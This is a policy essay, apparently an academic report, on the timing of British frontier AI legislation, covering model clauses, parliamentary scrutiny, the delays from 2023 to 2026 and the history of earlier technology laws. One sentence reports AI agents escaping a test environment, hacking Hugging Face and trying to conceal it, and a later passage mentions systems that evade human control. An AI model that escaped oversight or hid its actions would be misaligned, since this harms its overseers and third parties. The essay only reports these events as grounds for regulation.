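1. A developer that trains a model above the threshold must tell the regulator before training starts, take reasonable steps to find out whether the model has dangerous capabilities before releasing it, and publish a policy on how it will reduce the risk of severe harm.
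2. The Secretary of State must set the threshold by regulations, which both Houses must approve. The threshold may use training compute, results on capability tests, or another measure that the AI Safety Institute recommends.
3. The regulator must issue a code of practice describing reasonable steps. A developer may use other methods if it can show that they work at least as well. Both Houses must approve the first code, and either House may reject a revision.
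4. Every year the AI Safety Institute must publish a report on whether the threshold and the code still fit the most capable models. Within three months the Secretary of State must lay draft regulations to correct the threshold, or tell Parliament why it should stay as it is.
5. If new regulations bring more models under this clause, they apply only to training that starts after the regulations take effect.
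6. This clause expires after five years. At least six months before then, the Secretary of State must publish an independent review and ask both Houses to vote on extending the clause for five more years. They may extend it only once.

Subsection 2 lets the department correct a threshold without a new bill, which deals with the shortage of parliamentary time. Subsection 4 is aimed at rules that have become too weak, which companies are unlikely to report. The Institute would have to look for such rules every year, and the minister would have to answer in public. If the threshold went wrong the day after an Institute report, the next report would be twelve months away. The minister would then have three months to respond and Parliament would take up to six weeks, so the repair would take about sixteen and a half months in all. That is just inside the year and a half at which the early law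 became the better choice in the illustrative model. If the threshold went wrong halfway through the year, the repair would take less than eleven months. Both figures assume that the Institute notices at the first opportunity and that the minister agrees.

The expiry date weakens the second cause of lock-in, the money companies spend on complying. A company that knows from the start that the tests may change and the clause may end will plan for that, and has less reason to treat its compliance department as an investment worth defending.

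The clause does less about the habits of regulators and courts. The threshold and the code can change, but a court ruling on what "reasonable steps" means would stand until a higher court or Parliament overturned it. The clause also does little about other countries copying a British rule, unless they copy the yearly review as well. The choice to put duties on large developers would also be locked in. If the main danger came instead from people modifying small models, the minister could probably lower the threshold but could not move the duty to somebody else. Parliament could have granted a power to do that too, but members of the House of Lords would have fought it.

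### The Lords reports of 2021

On 24 November 2021 two House of Lords committees, the Delegated Powers Committee and the Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee, published reports on ministerial power. Both objected to skeleton bills because Parliament cannot know what it is agreeing to when it passes one, and both wanted ministers to declare and justify any such bill. In a report from the 1998–99 session, the Delegated Powers Committee had counted only four skeleton bills since its creation in 1992. By 2020 the two committees, with a third, were complaining to the government about a growing tendency to introduce them.

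Their basic test is that a bill should contain the principal aspects of a policy and leave only the detail of carrying it out to regulations. An AI bill in 2023 could easily have failed this test. The Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee called any bill premature if the government introduced it before resolving the detailed policy. In February 2024 DSIT had not answered its own questions in Box 5, so the committee could fairly have called a bill premature if it left the answers to delegated powers.

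Skeleton bills may not even save time. Ministers introduced the Childcare Bill in 2015 with much of its content missing. Gardiner told the Delegated Powers Committee that this did not ease the bill's passage, which stalled for months while "the policy caught up with the legislation". But she defended the use of a framework for the Cities and Local Government Devolution Bill, from the same year, as probably the only possible solution.

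This objection is much weaker against a narrower AI Act. A speaker in a Lords debate of January 2022, published in Parallel Parliament's *Legislation* (2022), said that delegated powers generally cause no trouble where the Act clearly states the policy and the regulations do not depart from it. The speaker said trouble starts when ministers use these powers to avoid scrutiny because they have not worked out the detail or find a bill too much bother. Under the model clause, the Act itself states who has duties, what they are and when they end. Leaving the threshold to regulations is a borderline case, since the threshold decides which companies the law covers. But when the Armed Forces Bill left a key definition to guidance, the Delegated Powers Committee asked for affirmative regulations instead, and subsection 2 requires these for the threshold.

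Peers could reasonably ask for more scrutiny. The Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee suggested a "super-affirmative" procedure for skeleton powers, which would let committees comment on a draft and propose amendments before the minister lays the final version. One existing enhanced procedure, for certain regulations left over from EU membership, requires the minister to publish a draft for at least 28 days first. Adding that step to the model clause would lengthen the process from 4–6 weeks to 8–10. This is still much faster than a bill, and it would give MPs and peers some influence over the content.

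The objection continued after 2021. In May 2022 the Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee reported further examples of ministers sidelining scrutiny, according to UK Parliament's *What next?* (2022), and in July 2024 PoliticsHome's *We must reset the balance of power between Parliament and the government* repeated the warning. An early AI bill would have reached the Lords during this argument. To get it passed, ministers would probably have had to put more of the policy in the Act itself, where it would have been harder to change later unless the Act also included a power to amend it.

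### Certainty, lobbying and renewal

Companies cannot rely on a rule that can change every year. DSIT saw this, and in Box 5 it asked about regulatory certainty and adaptable rules in the same question, then about avoiding barriers to companies entering the market. The burden would fall mainly on developers just below the threshold, who would not know whether next year's regulations would cover them. A developer halfway through an expensive training run would have the strongest complaint, but subsection 5 protects it. A developer that follows the code also knows that it has taken reasonable steps. Some uncertainty would remain, but companies faced uncertainty without a law too, since DSIT expected binding rules eventually and had set no date. Under the model clause they would at least know the date of each report.

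Lobbying is a harder problem. Companies could try to weaken the rules at every review, every change to the threshold and the renewal vote. The expiry date also helps the law's opponents. They would need the government to pass a repeal to end a permanent Act, but a temporary one may end if a minister just lets the date pass. Subsection 6 prevents this by making the minister ask for a vote, though a government with a large majority could still win a vote to let the clause expire.

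Parliament cannot amend regulations, which helps here because no company can persuade a friendly MP to add an exemption. Lobbyists would instead concentrate on the department before it drafted the regulations. They would do most damage if nobody outside the department could tell what had changed, so the Institute should publish its report before the minister decides. If the Institute recommended lowering the threshold and the minister left it unchanged, everyone could see that and ask why.

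The terrorism renewals show how little attention a renewal vote can get, but they may be a poor guide to an AI Act. Ministers were asking to keep powers that the government used, so they had good reason to want renewal to be routine. Restrictions on a rich industry would have determined opponents, so a well-attended debate seems more likely. A brief debate also matters less if the minister has corrected the threshold every year, because the law that Parliament renews would already be up to date. Even if the debate were brief, the Act could be extended only once, so after ten years the government would have to bring a new bill, which MPs and peers could amend line by line.

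This would also create a risk that the law would lapse after ten years because of a crowded legislative programme. Parliament could avoid that by allowing a further one-year extension while a new bill was before it. If the law lapsed anyway, companies would have spent money complying with a law that no longer existed, and the regulator's staff would probably leave for other jobs. Legally, though, Britain would be back where it was in early 2024, with no statute on frontier AI.

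## The case that waiting also becomes hard to undo

Having no statute on frontier AI is itself a legal position, under which a developer can train a model of any capability in Britain and release it without telling the government, so long as it breaks no general law. Supporters of early legislation can argue that the lock-in argument also applies to this position. If companies, officials and other countries would have adapted to an early Act and made it hard to change, they may also adapt to having no Act and make that hard to change too.

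### Path dependence and policy drift

Political scientists call this kind of process path dependence. Paul Pierson's *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000) argues that each step along a path can make it harder to leave. People invest in setting up an arrangement, learn to work within it, coordinate with others who use it, and come to expect it to last. Pierson thought politics especially prone to this, partly because politicians have short time horizons and political institutions usually favour the status quo.

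Companies can also become locked in to having no law, for example by planning their releases on the assumption that no tests are compulsory. But this effect is probably weaker than lock-in to an existing law, because a developer without legal duties has spent nothing on complying, and a new law would mainly slow it down.

A second idea, policy drift, fits the absence of a law better. Jacob Hacker's *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (2004) uses the term for policies whose effects change because the world changes while the formal rules stay the same. The American federal minimum wage, for example, stayed at $7.25 an hour for more than fifteen years from 2009, so inflation cut its value without any vote in Congress. Anyone who wanted its value to fall only had to block an increase.

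Britain's lack of a frontier law has drifted in this sense. In early 2024 it left the makers of chatbots free of special duties. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), reports that in the summer of 2026 agents running on an OpenAI model escaped a test environment, hacked into the machine learning company Hugging Face and tried to conceal what they had done. The makers of systems that can do this are now also free of special duties, though Parliament never decided that they should be. A decision to have no rule can therefore go out of date, just as a rule can.

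A statute can contain a review clause, but nothing obliges a minister to report each year on whether having no law still makes sense. DSIT attached no date to its conditions for legislating. Whittlestone, Shaffer Shane and Robinson criticised this the week DSIT published the conditions, in *The UK is heading in the right direction on AI regulation*, written for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. They called the conditions "extremely broadly defined" and asked for deadlines, a way of deciding whether companies were keeping their voluntary commitments, and a timetable for checking.

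### What could keep a country without a law

People who build a business in a country without legal duties on AI may later oppose introducing them. In a Commons debate on AI safety in December 2025, an MP who once worked for the communications regulator Ofcom cited the internet as a precedent. The MP said Britain had held back from regulating the internet in order to support innovation, and that large consolidated companies have largely taken it over (Westminster Brief). The MP did not show that the lack of regulation caused the consolidation, which also happened in other countries.

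A government that is paying for an industry to grow also has a reason to avoid imposing costs on it. In the same debate (Parallel Parliament, 2025), the AI minister Kanishka Narayan promoted a "sovereign AI unit" with almost £500 million to build up AI in Britain, and a growth lab that would relax some rules so that firms could experiment.

The largest developers, though, have not behaved like defenders of the status quo. TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK* reported in September 2026 that OpenAI wanted governments to set mandatory safety requirements for frontier companies, including independent assessments. The article noted that rich companies can absorb the cost more easily than their rivals. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed principles for AI legislation in a November essay, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks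 Near 'Tipping Point'*. Companies can support legislation in general and still fight a particular duty, but on this evidence the claim that inaction gains defenders is weak, at least for the companies a frontier law would cover.

Voluntary commitments are a more convincing mechanism. They make a law look less urgent, and companies can withdraw them. Anthropic was among the companies that published safety policies before the Bletchley summit, and its policy included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It rewrote the policy in February 2026 and, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change was understandable, because a company that stops alone may lose its place to a less careful rival. A statute deals with this problem better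 than a promise because it also binds the rivals. However, a British statute would have bound only companies that train or sell models in Britain, and in 2024 DSIT had not decided whether a law should ever require a pause, so an early Act might well have left this pledge out.

At Bletchley, leading developers agreed to let the AI Safety Institute test their models. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, MPs found in May 2024 that the institute had been unable to carry out its planned pre-release tests on some developers' models. The MPs wanted the next government to name any company that had refused access, but this was about the strongest sanction available. Whittlestone and her co-authors had warned three months earlier that voluntary agreements could break down, and that relying on them could make the government too deferential to the industry. A department that needs a company's goodwill to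 see its models has a reason not to threaten that company with a law.

Foreign rules can also become the standard while Britain waits. In February 2024 the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones told PoliticsHome that standards were converging under the EU's AI Act and that Britain was being left behind. He was "fairly relaxed" about this because he thought Britain had already missed its chance. Parliament could still legislate later, but it would gain less by doing so. The better-designed law that was supposed to justify the wait loses much of its value if companies have already built their procedures around foreign rules.

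A shortage of parliamentary time delays passing a late law as well as amending an early one, but a delegated power can avoid only the second delay. Ministers can create a new regime of duties by regulations only if an Act already gives them the power to do so. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, told PoliticsHome that a government would need a year or longer to pass an AI law. Whittlestone and her co-authors expected it to take several years.

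If ministers wait long enough, they may legislate in a panic. Birtwistle warned against waiting for a scandal like the Post Office's, in which prosecutors relied on faulty accounting software to convict hundreds of innocent people who ran local branches. The Institute for Government's concerns about errors in fast-tracked laws would apply to such a law. The closest British test so far is the cyberattack in late November 2026 on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said the attackers had used AI tools, but his government did not rush out a new law in the first days afterwards.

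### How British ministers postponed a law, 2023 to 2026

MPs warned against delay before Sunak gave his speech. On 31 August 2023, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published an interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence*, calling for a tightly focused AI bill in the next King's Speech, where the government announces its legislative programme. The committee feared that if Britain passed no new law for three years, legislation such as the EU's AI Act could become the standard and be hard to displace. It also calculated that if ministers did not legislate in that session, an election would probably delay any law until late 2025.

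The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee did not keep this position for long. In February 2024 its chair, the Conservative MP Greg Clark, told PoliticsHome that Britain should not blindly follow the EU, which he said was legislating before it knew what legislation it needed. He would speed up regulation if companies failed to comply with the regulators' approach or a gap emerged in the regulators' powers. The committee's last publication before the 2024 election, *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, endorsed regulating by sector. Yet the same inquiry had found the problem with access to models, which looks very much like the gap Clark described.

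In opposition, Labour accused the government of lagging behind. Its 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", and the new Labour government made a similar commitment in that year's King's Speech, according to Rough. Ministers then delayed the bill more than once, and the reasons changed.

The Guardian's *UK delays plans to regulate AI as ministers seek to align with Trump administration* (2025) gave the first reason for the delay, citing unnamed Labour sources. Ministers had meant to publish the bill before Christmas 2024 and now did not expect it before the summer. In June 2025 the newspaper reported a further delay of at least a year, because the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, wanted a more comprehensive bill that would also cover copyright. Kyle's priorities were already clear in January 2025. His letter sending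 the final International AI Safety Report to the science committee's new chair opened with the government's plan to use AI to accelerate growth (Kyle, 2025).

On 7 September 2026, fifteen months after the June delay, the government updated the Commons on its AI plans, which included no frontier bill. It did respond to the summer's incidents, and Rough describes a planned team to deal with incidents involving AI agents. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill and a single regulator. LBC's *UK 'ill-equipped' to prevent 'serious human rights threats' of AI* summarises the committee's case: existing laws that could apply to AI focus on users instead of designers, and regulators have no power to test systems before release.

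By then the committee's chair, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, had introduced his own bill to ban artificial superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that would surpass human intellect. More than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support it, but the government refused (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

Narayan, by then in the Cabinet, gave another reason that autumn. He said that Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, and that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there, so he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes a lawyer who thought the copyright claim overstated the law. Copyright owners can sue a developer that trains on unlicensed material, but that is different from a ban on training. Narayan's argument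 also has little to do with models trained abroad and sold in Britain, which are the ones most British people use.

On 12 October 2026 Narayan told an audience at Imperial College London that the government would "legislate wherever necessary" but would not look to law alone (Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). He did not name such a law in that passage. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published the same day, said ministers would consider how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, and would explore protecting essential services from AI systems that evade human control. They would do this through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament, and the wider rules around it.

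The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called for much more in *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026. It found that Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety and identified ten gaps, including the lack of any power to see models, require incident reports or stop a release. The committee wanted an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session and a regulator separate from the AI Security Institute (the AI Safety Institute's name since 2025). It also warned ministers not to let the search for an international agreement delay protection at home, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

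Twelve days later Burnham gave evidence to the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of other committees. He read from a letter in which the AI Security Institute said it believed, though it was "highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. He proposed four principles: human control, transparency from developers, independent checks on them, and AI that serves the public good. He presented these as the start of a conversation about global guardrails, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. He said some people in the leading companies had told him that intervention was needed.

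The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) announced a Cabinet committee on AI and an aim to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The only bill it promised to pass was the cyber bill. On transparency, which Burnham had just made one of his four principles, he "asked" the companies to cooperate. By early December 2026 the position in law was roughly this:

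| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Binding rules on developers of the most powerful models | Labour promised them in 2024; ministers have introduced no bill |
| AI safety regulations under the Crime and Policing Act 2026 | Ministers have the power, mainly for illegal AI-generated content, but had not used it by mid-October |
| Reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses | Ministers are considering it through the cyber bill and related rules |
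| Cyber security duties for government services | Ministers promise an amendment committing them to a review |
| AI Safety and Security Bill, with a new regulator | A Commons committee recommends it |
| Ban on superintelligence | A backbench bill proposes it; the government opposes it |
| Manchester Compact | Burnham hopes for agreement at the G20 summit in November 2027 |

None of these yet places a binding duty on a company specifically as a frontier model developer. If ministers accepted the committee's timetable, a bill would probably start in 2027 and take five to ten months, so the law might pass in late 2027 or early 2028. That would be about four years after DSIT's February 2024 response.

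The earlier illustrative calculation assumed a wait of two years. With a four-year wait, the loss from waiting rises from 8 to 16, still below the early law's 21.6. But the early law becomes the better choice if ministers could have repaired a bad rule within about three years, compared with a year and a half under the two-year wait. It would be much easier to draft a law that could be repaired within three years.

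### What Britain kept by waiting

The best argument against this second reply is that the absence of a law is legally very easy to end. Parliament has no rulings or compliance habits to undo, so British ministers could adopt the Commons committee's whole design without first dismantling another one, as California and the EU would have to. If ministers decide on a bill, a government with a Commons majority should be able to pass it.

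Britain also gained expertise while it waited. In the Liaison Committee, Burnham credited Sunak with founding the institute and called it a global asset. Narayan said in his October speech that it had over a hundred technical experts. The Associated Press (2026) reported that its American counterpart receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget. Narayan compared the institute with the factory inspectors of 1833. Earlier laws to protect children in mills had achieved little because the state could not enforce them. A frontier AI law passed in 2023 could have had the same weakness, since nobody in government then had much experience of testing frontier models.

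This is a good argument for building the institute but a weaker one for having no law, because a statutory right to see models would have helped the institute learn. The Commons committee likewise says that voluntary cooperation does not currently guarantee that the institute will see a model before release or hear about an incident.

The questions the government needed to answer before legislating also seem to have changed little since February 2024. In November 2026 the committee was still asking ministers to define acceptable risks, appoint a regulator and give it power to stop a release. Officials now know far more about what models can do, but the remaining questions are mostly political, and more testing will not settle how much risk the public should accept. On these questions, the extra years helped less than advocates of waiting assumed.

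The bill also grew while ministers waited. MPs wanted a tightly focused bill in 2023. By 2025 Kyle wanted to include copyright, and in 2026 the human rights committee wanted protections covering the whole supply chain and lifecycle of AI. A broad bill has more opponents and takes longer to draft. The government could still choose a narrow one, but each year of delay brings more demands for additions.

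### Entrenchment or ordinary politics

A long delay can happen even if nothing has become harder to change. If the government has a fixed chance $q$ of passing a frontier law in any year, the average wait is $1/q$ years, so a one-in-four chance gives an average wait of four years. Entrenchment would mean that waiting itself lowers $q$. In the basic version of the illustrative calculation, waiting is the better choice as long as the average wait is below 5.4 years, which requires $q$ to stay above about 0.19.

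Most of the British record looks like an ordinary low $q$. An election intervened, ministers changed, and AI competed with other priorities. When Burnham entered office in July 2026, AI seemed largely peripheral to him, according to a Financial Times assessment quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that he told the Liaison Committee he had to be persuaded to put an AI minister in the Cabinet. Ministers did not give companies' reliance on having no duties as a reason for delay. The chance of a law also seems to have risen in the second half of 2026, as committees and some of the companies asked for binding rules, whereas strong entrenchment would have lowered it.

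The changing reasons count against ministers' own account. In 2024 they said they would legislate once they understood the risks and knew that voluntary measures were not enough. By 2025, according to the Guardian's reports, they were delaying to stay close to Washington and to draft a larger bill. In 2026 Narayan said that existing law was already sufficient. Since the justification changed and the outcome didn't, the stated conditions were probably not what was holding the law back. The government's wish to attract AI investment may be part of the real cause. An outsider would find it hard to separate that wish from entrenchment, because ministers who want the investment can see without any lobbying that new duties might discourage it.

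Waiting does seem to have made it harder for Britain to pass a law in one respect. In early 2024 a British law would have joined an EU Act close to adoption and an American executive order that required the largest developers to report to their government. By 2025 Donald Trump was president, and British ministers reportedly put off their bill to avoid a clash with him. He has since said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Britain kept the legal power to act, but using it became diplomatically harder. This did not require any group inside Britain to defend the absence of a law, and another change in American policy could reverse it.

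## How earlier British technology laws aged

The illustrative calculation assumed that a misfitting rule would stay in force for four years before anyone repaired it. Four earlier British technology laws give some idea of whether that is realistic. They cover embryo research (1990), computer hacking (1990), communications records (2014) and online safety (2023).

### Embryo research and cloning

The 1990 law on embryos created a regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), to license fertility clinics and embryo research. Its drafters had to decide what an embryo was. In section 1 of the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* they chose "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete". Parliament also banned one form of cloning, in which a scientist replaces the nucleus of a cell of an embryo. (The nucleus holds most of a cell's DNA.)

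In February 1997 researchers near Edinburgh announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, by removing the nucleus from an unfertilised egg and putting in the DNA of an adult cell. Read literally, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 did not seem to regulate the use of this method with human cells. Its definition of an embryo required fertilisation, which would not take place. Its ban on replacing the nucleus of an embryo's cell did not seem to apply either, because an unfertilised egg is not an embryo.

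Ministers assumed that the Act covered cloned embryos anyway. In January 2001 they used a delegated power in the Act to widen the purposes for which the HFEA could license research. By then Bruno Quintavalle, a campaigner for the Pro-Life Alliance, had gone to court to argue that the Act did not cover cloned embryos. According to a written answer in Hansard, the High Court considered his application on 26 January and postponed it to a full hearing in June or later.

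On 15 November 2001 Mr Justice Crane agreed with Quintavalle. He held that a cloned cell could not be an embryo "where fertilisation is complete", according to the case summary *Regina (on the Application of Bruno Quintavalle on Behalf of Pro-Life Alliance)*. The ruling left no law against trying to produce a cloned baby. Ministers introduced a bill within a week, and it became the Human Reproductive Cloning Act on 4 December, nineteen days after the judgment. The Act made it a crime to place in a woman an embryo created by any means other than fertilisation, but it did not address research.

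The government also appealed, and won in the Court of Appeal in January 2002 and in the House of Lords, then the highest court, in March 2003. The Lords looked to Parliament's purpose in 1990, which was to regulate live human embryos outside the body, and reasoned that Parliament could not have meant to leave out a kind that nobody expected. They therefore read the words about fertilisation as fixing the moment when an ordinary embryo came under the Act, not as limiting the Act to fertilised embryos.

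E-Law Resources' guide for law students, *R v S of S for Health ex parte Quintavalle*, quotes Lord Bingham as saying that a court should give effect to Parliament's purpose "within the permissible bounds of interpretation". Lord Steyn added that judges should generally treat Acts as "always speaking", which lets them apply old words to present conditions. He made an exception for Acts that deal only with a particular problem, according to the summary in *Regina v Secretary of State for Health ex parte Quintavalle*.

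Progress Educational Trust's *Interpreting the House of Lords decision on cloning* describes a "huge sigh of relief" among legislators and scientists. *Cell phoney*, an article in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, explains that if cloning had fallen outside the Act, creating and using cloned embryos would have been unregulated. It also notes that the case drew the courts into fundamental ethical dilemmas, which Parliament might have preferred to settle itself.

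The ruling counts against the lock-in argument, because judges updated an obsolete definition without new legislation. But they could do so only because the question was whether the word "embryo" covered a cloned embryo. A court could not read a threshold of $10^{25}$ as $10^{24}$. The update also depended on somebody bringing a case, and the law was in doubt for more than two years while the courts dealt with it.

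Parliament took much longer to change the wording. The government promised in January 2004 to review and update the Act, and in August 2005 it began a consultation that covered the definition of an embryo. Pincock's *UK consults on embryo law* quotes Caroline Flint, the public health minister, as saying that the Act had "stood the test of time well". The Department of Health (2006) then published proposals, and Parliament passed a new Act in November 2008, nearly five years after the promise and almost twelve after Dolly. The department later described the new Act's primary purpose as updating the 1990 provisions while keeping the basic principles.

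The new definition of an embryo includes an egg going through any process that could produce one. Parliament also let ministers widen the definition by regulations if developments in science or medicine made that necessary or desirable.

Parliament added another power, to allow treatments that prevent serious mitochondrial disease. Mitochondria, which supply a cell's energy, have a little DNA of their own. Children inherit it from their mothers, and faults in it can be fatal. Doctors can avoid passing on the faults by moving the parents' nuclear DNA into an egg or embryo with healthy mitochondria from a donor. That changes what later generations inherit, which the Act otherwise prohibits in treatment.

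Ministers used the power in 2015. The Commons approved the regulations by 382 votes to 128 on 3 February, and the Lords by 280 to 48 three weeks later. Parliament acted quickly, but the preparation had taken about four years because the government first wanted expert reviews of the science and public consultations. Changing an AI threshold would need less moral debate but would still need evidence.

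The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 bars researchers from keeping an embryo beyond 14 days, or beyond the appearance of the primitive streak (the first sign of the body's axis) if that comes sooner. This limit has never changed. For a quarter of a century it made no practical difference, because nobody could keep embryos alive in a laboratory for that long. In 2016 two teams grew them for 12 to 13 days and stopped because of the limit. Some scientists now want a longer period, but that would require a new Act.

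It isn't clear that the 14-day limit on embryo research is obsolete. Parliament chose it as a moral line, which has an effect only when somebody wants to cross it. But a compute threshold is only a proxy for danger, and that proxy can become inaccurate.

### Communications data and an expiry date

The Data Retention and Investigatory Powers Act 2014 (DRIPA) let ministers order telephone and internet companies to keep records of their customers' communications for up to a year. The records covered things like who contacted whom and when, but not what they said. Companies had been keeping them under rules based on an EU directive, which the EU's Court of Justice declared invalid in April 2014. British ministers wanted companies to continue keeping the records, so Parliament passed DRIPA in four days that July.

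Parliament used the same Act to update an older law. Ministers wanted to make clear that the definition of a telecommunications service in the surveillance Act of 2000 included newer services such as webmail. The Open Rights Group, which campaigns for digital rights, noted the wider scope on its page *Data Retention and Investigatory Powers Act 2014*.

Section 8(3) of the *Data Retention and Investigatory Powers Act 2014* set the main powers, including the changes to the older law, to expire on 31 December 2016. A court judgment republished by GUARDINT, a research project on surveillance oversight, describes this as "putting the onus on Parliament" to pass a new Act by then. The Open Rights Group was sceptical of this deadline in 2014 because governments had extended sunset clauses before.

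The sunset clause in the *Data Retention and Investigatory Powers Act 2014* (DRIPA) worked in this case, and Parliament replaced a hurried law with one that MPs and peers had examined at length. Ministers introduced the Investigatory Powers Bill in March 2016, and it became law almost nine months later, on 29 November. It removed DRIPA's retention powers on 30 December, one day before they would have expired.

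But the replacement kept a serious fault. Several claimants, including the MPs David Davis and Tom Watson, had challenged DRIPA in the High Court. In July 2015 the judges ruled that the retention power was inconsistent with EU law, partly because no court or independent body had to approve access to the records beforehand (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, *Davis & Ors v SSHD*, 2015). The government appealed, and the 2016 Act still let police forces and other public bodies approve most of their own access. Ministers corrected this by regulations in October 2018, after another defeat in court and more than three years after the first ruling.

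DRIPA is weak evidence about obsolescence because a court ruling overtook it, not a new technology. It is better evidence about sunset clauses. An expiry date can make ministers introduce a bill on time, but it can't make them fix the old law's faults, particularly when they like the law as it is.

### Computer misuse

Parliament passed a law on hacking in 1990 because a prosecution under an older statute had failed. In the mid-1980s Robert Schifreen and Stephen Gold broke into Prestel, an early online information service run by British Telecom. Prosecutors charged them with forgery, but the House of Lords held in 1988 that the forgery law did not cover what they had done. The Lords declined to read that law as broadly as judges read the definition of an embryo fifteen years later.

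The *Computer Misuse Act 1990* made it an offence to gain unauthorised access to computer material. According to Mondaq's *Computer Misuse And Hacking Offences*, a guide by criminal defence lawyers, a prosecutor must show that the defendant made a computer perform some function, intended to access a program or data, and knew that the access was unauthorised. Parliament did not define "computer". Lawyers can still argue about borderline cases, such as a server that only stores data, but prosecutors have been able to use the offence against people who broke into devices that did not exist in 1990.

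Narrower wording in the same Act aged less well. The Act also made it an offence to modify the contents of a computer without authority, but a denial-of-service attack, which floods a website with so much traffic that it stops working, may not obviously modify anything. In 2006 Parliament replaced the offence with a broader one about impairing a computer's operation, which came into force in 2008.

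The bigger complaint today is that section 1 contains no defence for someone who breaks into a system with good intentions. Security researchers look for weaknesses in other people's systems so that the owners can fix them, and many study the servers that criminals use. They often do this without permission. The CyberUp Campaign, which represents people in the security industry, has pressed for a defence since January 2020. In evidence that UK Parliament published in January 2026, it said that the law effectively criminalised much of this work and might push companies towards foreign services. The campaign's backers would gain from a change, but ministers have accepted much of the argument.

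Ministers have been slow to reform the Computer Misuse Act. During debates on a data bill that became law in 2025, Lord Holmes proposed a statutory defence, but the science minister, Lord Vallance, asked him to withdraw it, according to the CyberUp Campaign's *In the Press*. On 3 December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, promised a defence for researchers who follow certain safeguards (Computing, *Government to reform Computer Misuse Act*, 2025). In a written answer in February 2026, Jarvis still described the review of the Act as ongoing (Parallel Parliament, *Cybersecurity*, 2026).

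The next day, MPs examining the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill debated two new clauses on the subject. One would have made ministers review within a year whether changing the 1990 Act could help protect essential services. The other would have made them review the need for a defence, according to TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18* (2026). The two MPs who proposed the clauses withdrew them after ministers gave assurances, according to the CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as CMA Amendments withdrawn at Committee Stage from CSR Bill*.

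The King's Speech in May 2026 included a National Security Bill, which ministers said would update the 1990 Act. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* reported, citing people briefed on the plans, that the proposed defence was so narrow that most researchers would be no better off. On 3 December 2026 the Cabinet Office said the bill would also include measures against ransomware, but Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Plans Ransomware Payment Ban and Mandatory Reporting For Firms* noted that it gave no timetable. Nearly seven years after the campaign began, the defence for researchers was still only a proposal.

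Part of the delay may come from a drafting problem, since any defence that protects researchers might also give criminals an excuse. But ministers can move faster when they want to. In June 2026 they introduced a separate bill against hostile foreign organisations and expected it to become law as early as the following month, according to the Home Office's *New powers to crack down on hostile foreign state organisations* (2026).

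AI has made the gap in the Computer Misuse Act 1990 more serious. Sabeen Malik of the security company Rapid7 told Computer Weekly that defenders now need to search for weaknesses automatically and at great speed, which nobody drafting the Act had in mind. The wording still covers an AI system's break-ins if prosecutors can show that a person had the necessary intent, but it also covers a defender's AI system doing the same thing for good reasons.

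### Online safety and chatbots

The Online Safety Act 2023 took four and a half years to go from white paper to law. The government published the white paper in April 2019 and introduced a bill in March 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the bill became law on 26 October 2023, the day Sunak said in a speech that Britain would not rush to regulate AI.

The Online Safety Act 2023 requires online services to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content and of harm to children, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces these duties. The Act mainly covers search engines and "user-to-user" services, where people can see what other users post, but it also covers providers of pornography. Its drafters provided for automated accounts that post on social networks, which were already a familiar nuisance, but not for a person talking privately to a chatbot.

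The Act still covers some chatbots. Ofcom explained in November 2024 that the Act applies where users can share the chatbots they make with other users, or where a tool searches several websites. A chatbot that has neither feature and cannot produce pornography falls outside the Act. A child could therefore get dangerous advice from a private chatbot whose provider had none of the duties a forum would have if another user posted the same words there.

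Ministers acknowledged the gap during 2025 and considered legislating. The gap limited Ofcom's response in January 2026, after people used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, to make sexualised images of real people. Ofcom opened an investigation into X, the social network where the images were spreading, but said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the standalone Grok service.

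Parliament then passed the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which gave ministers the power to make AI safety regulations. By mid-October they had not used it, nearly four years after ChatGPT's release and almost three after the Online Safety Act became law. The gap remained, although ministers could now close at least the part about illegal content without another bill.

Other parts of the Online Safety Act were much easier to change. The Act let ministers add to the list of "priority" offences, against which services must take the strictest precautions, and in 2024 they added sharing intimate images without consent. They had no similar power to add a new kind of service.

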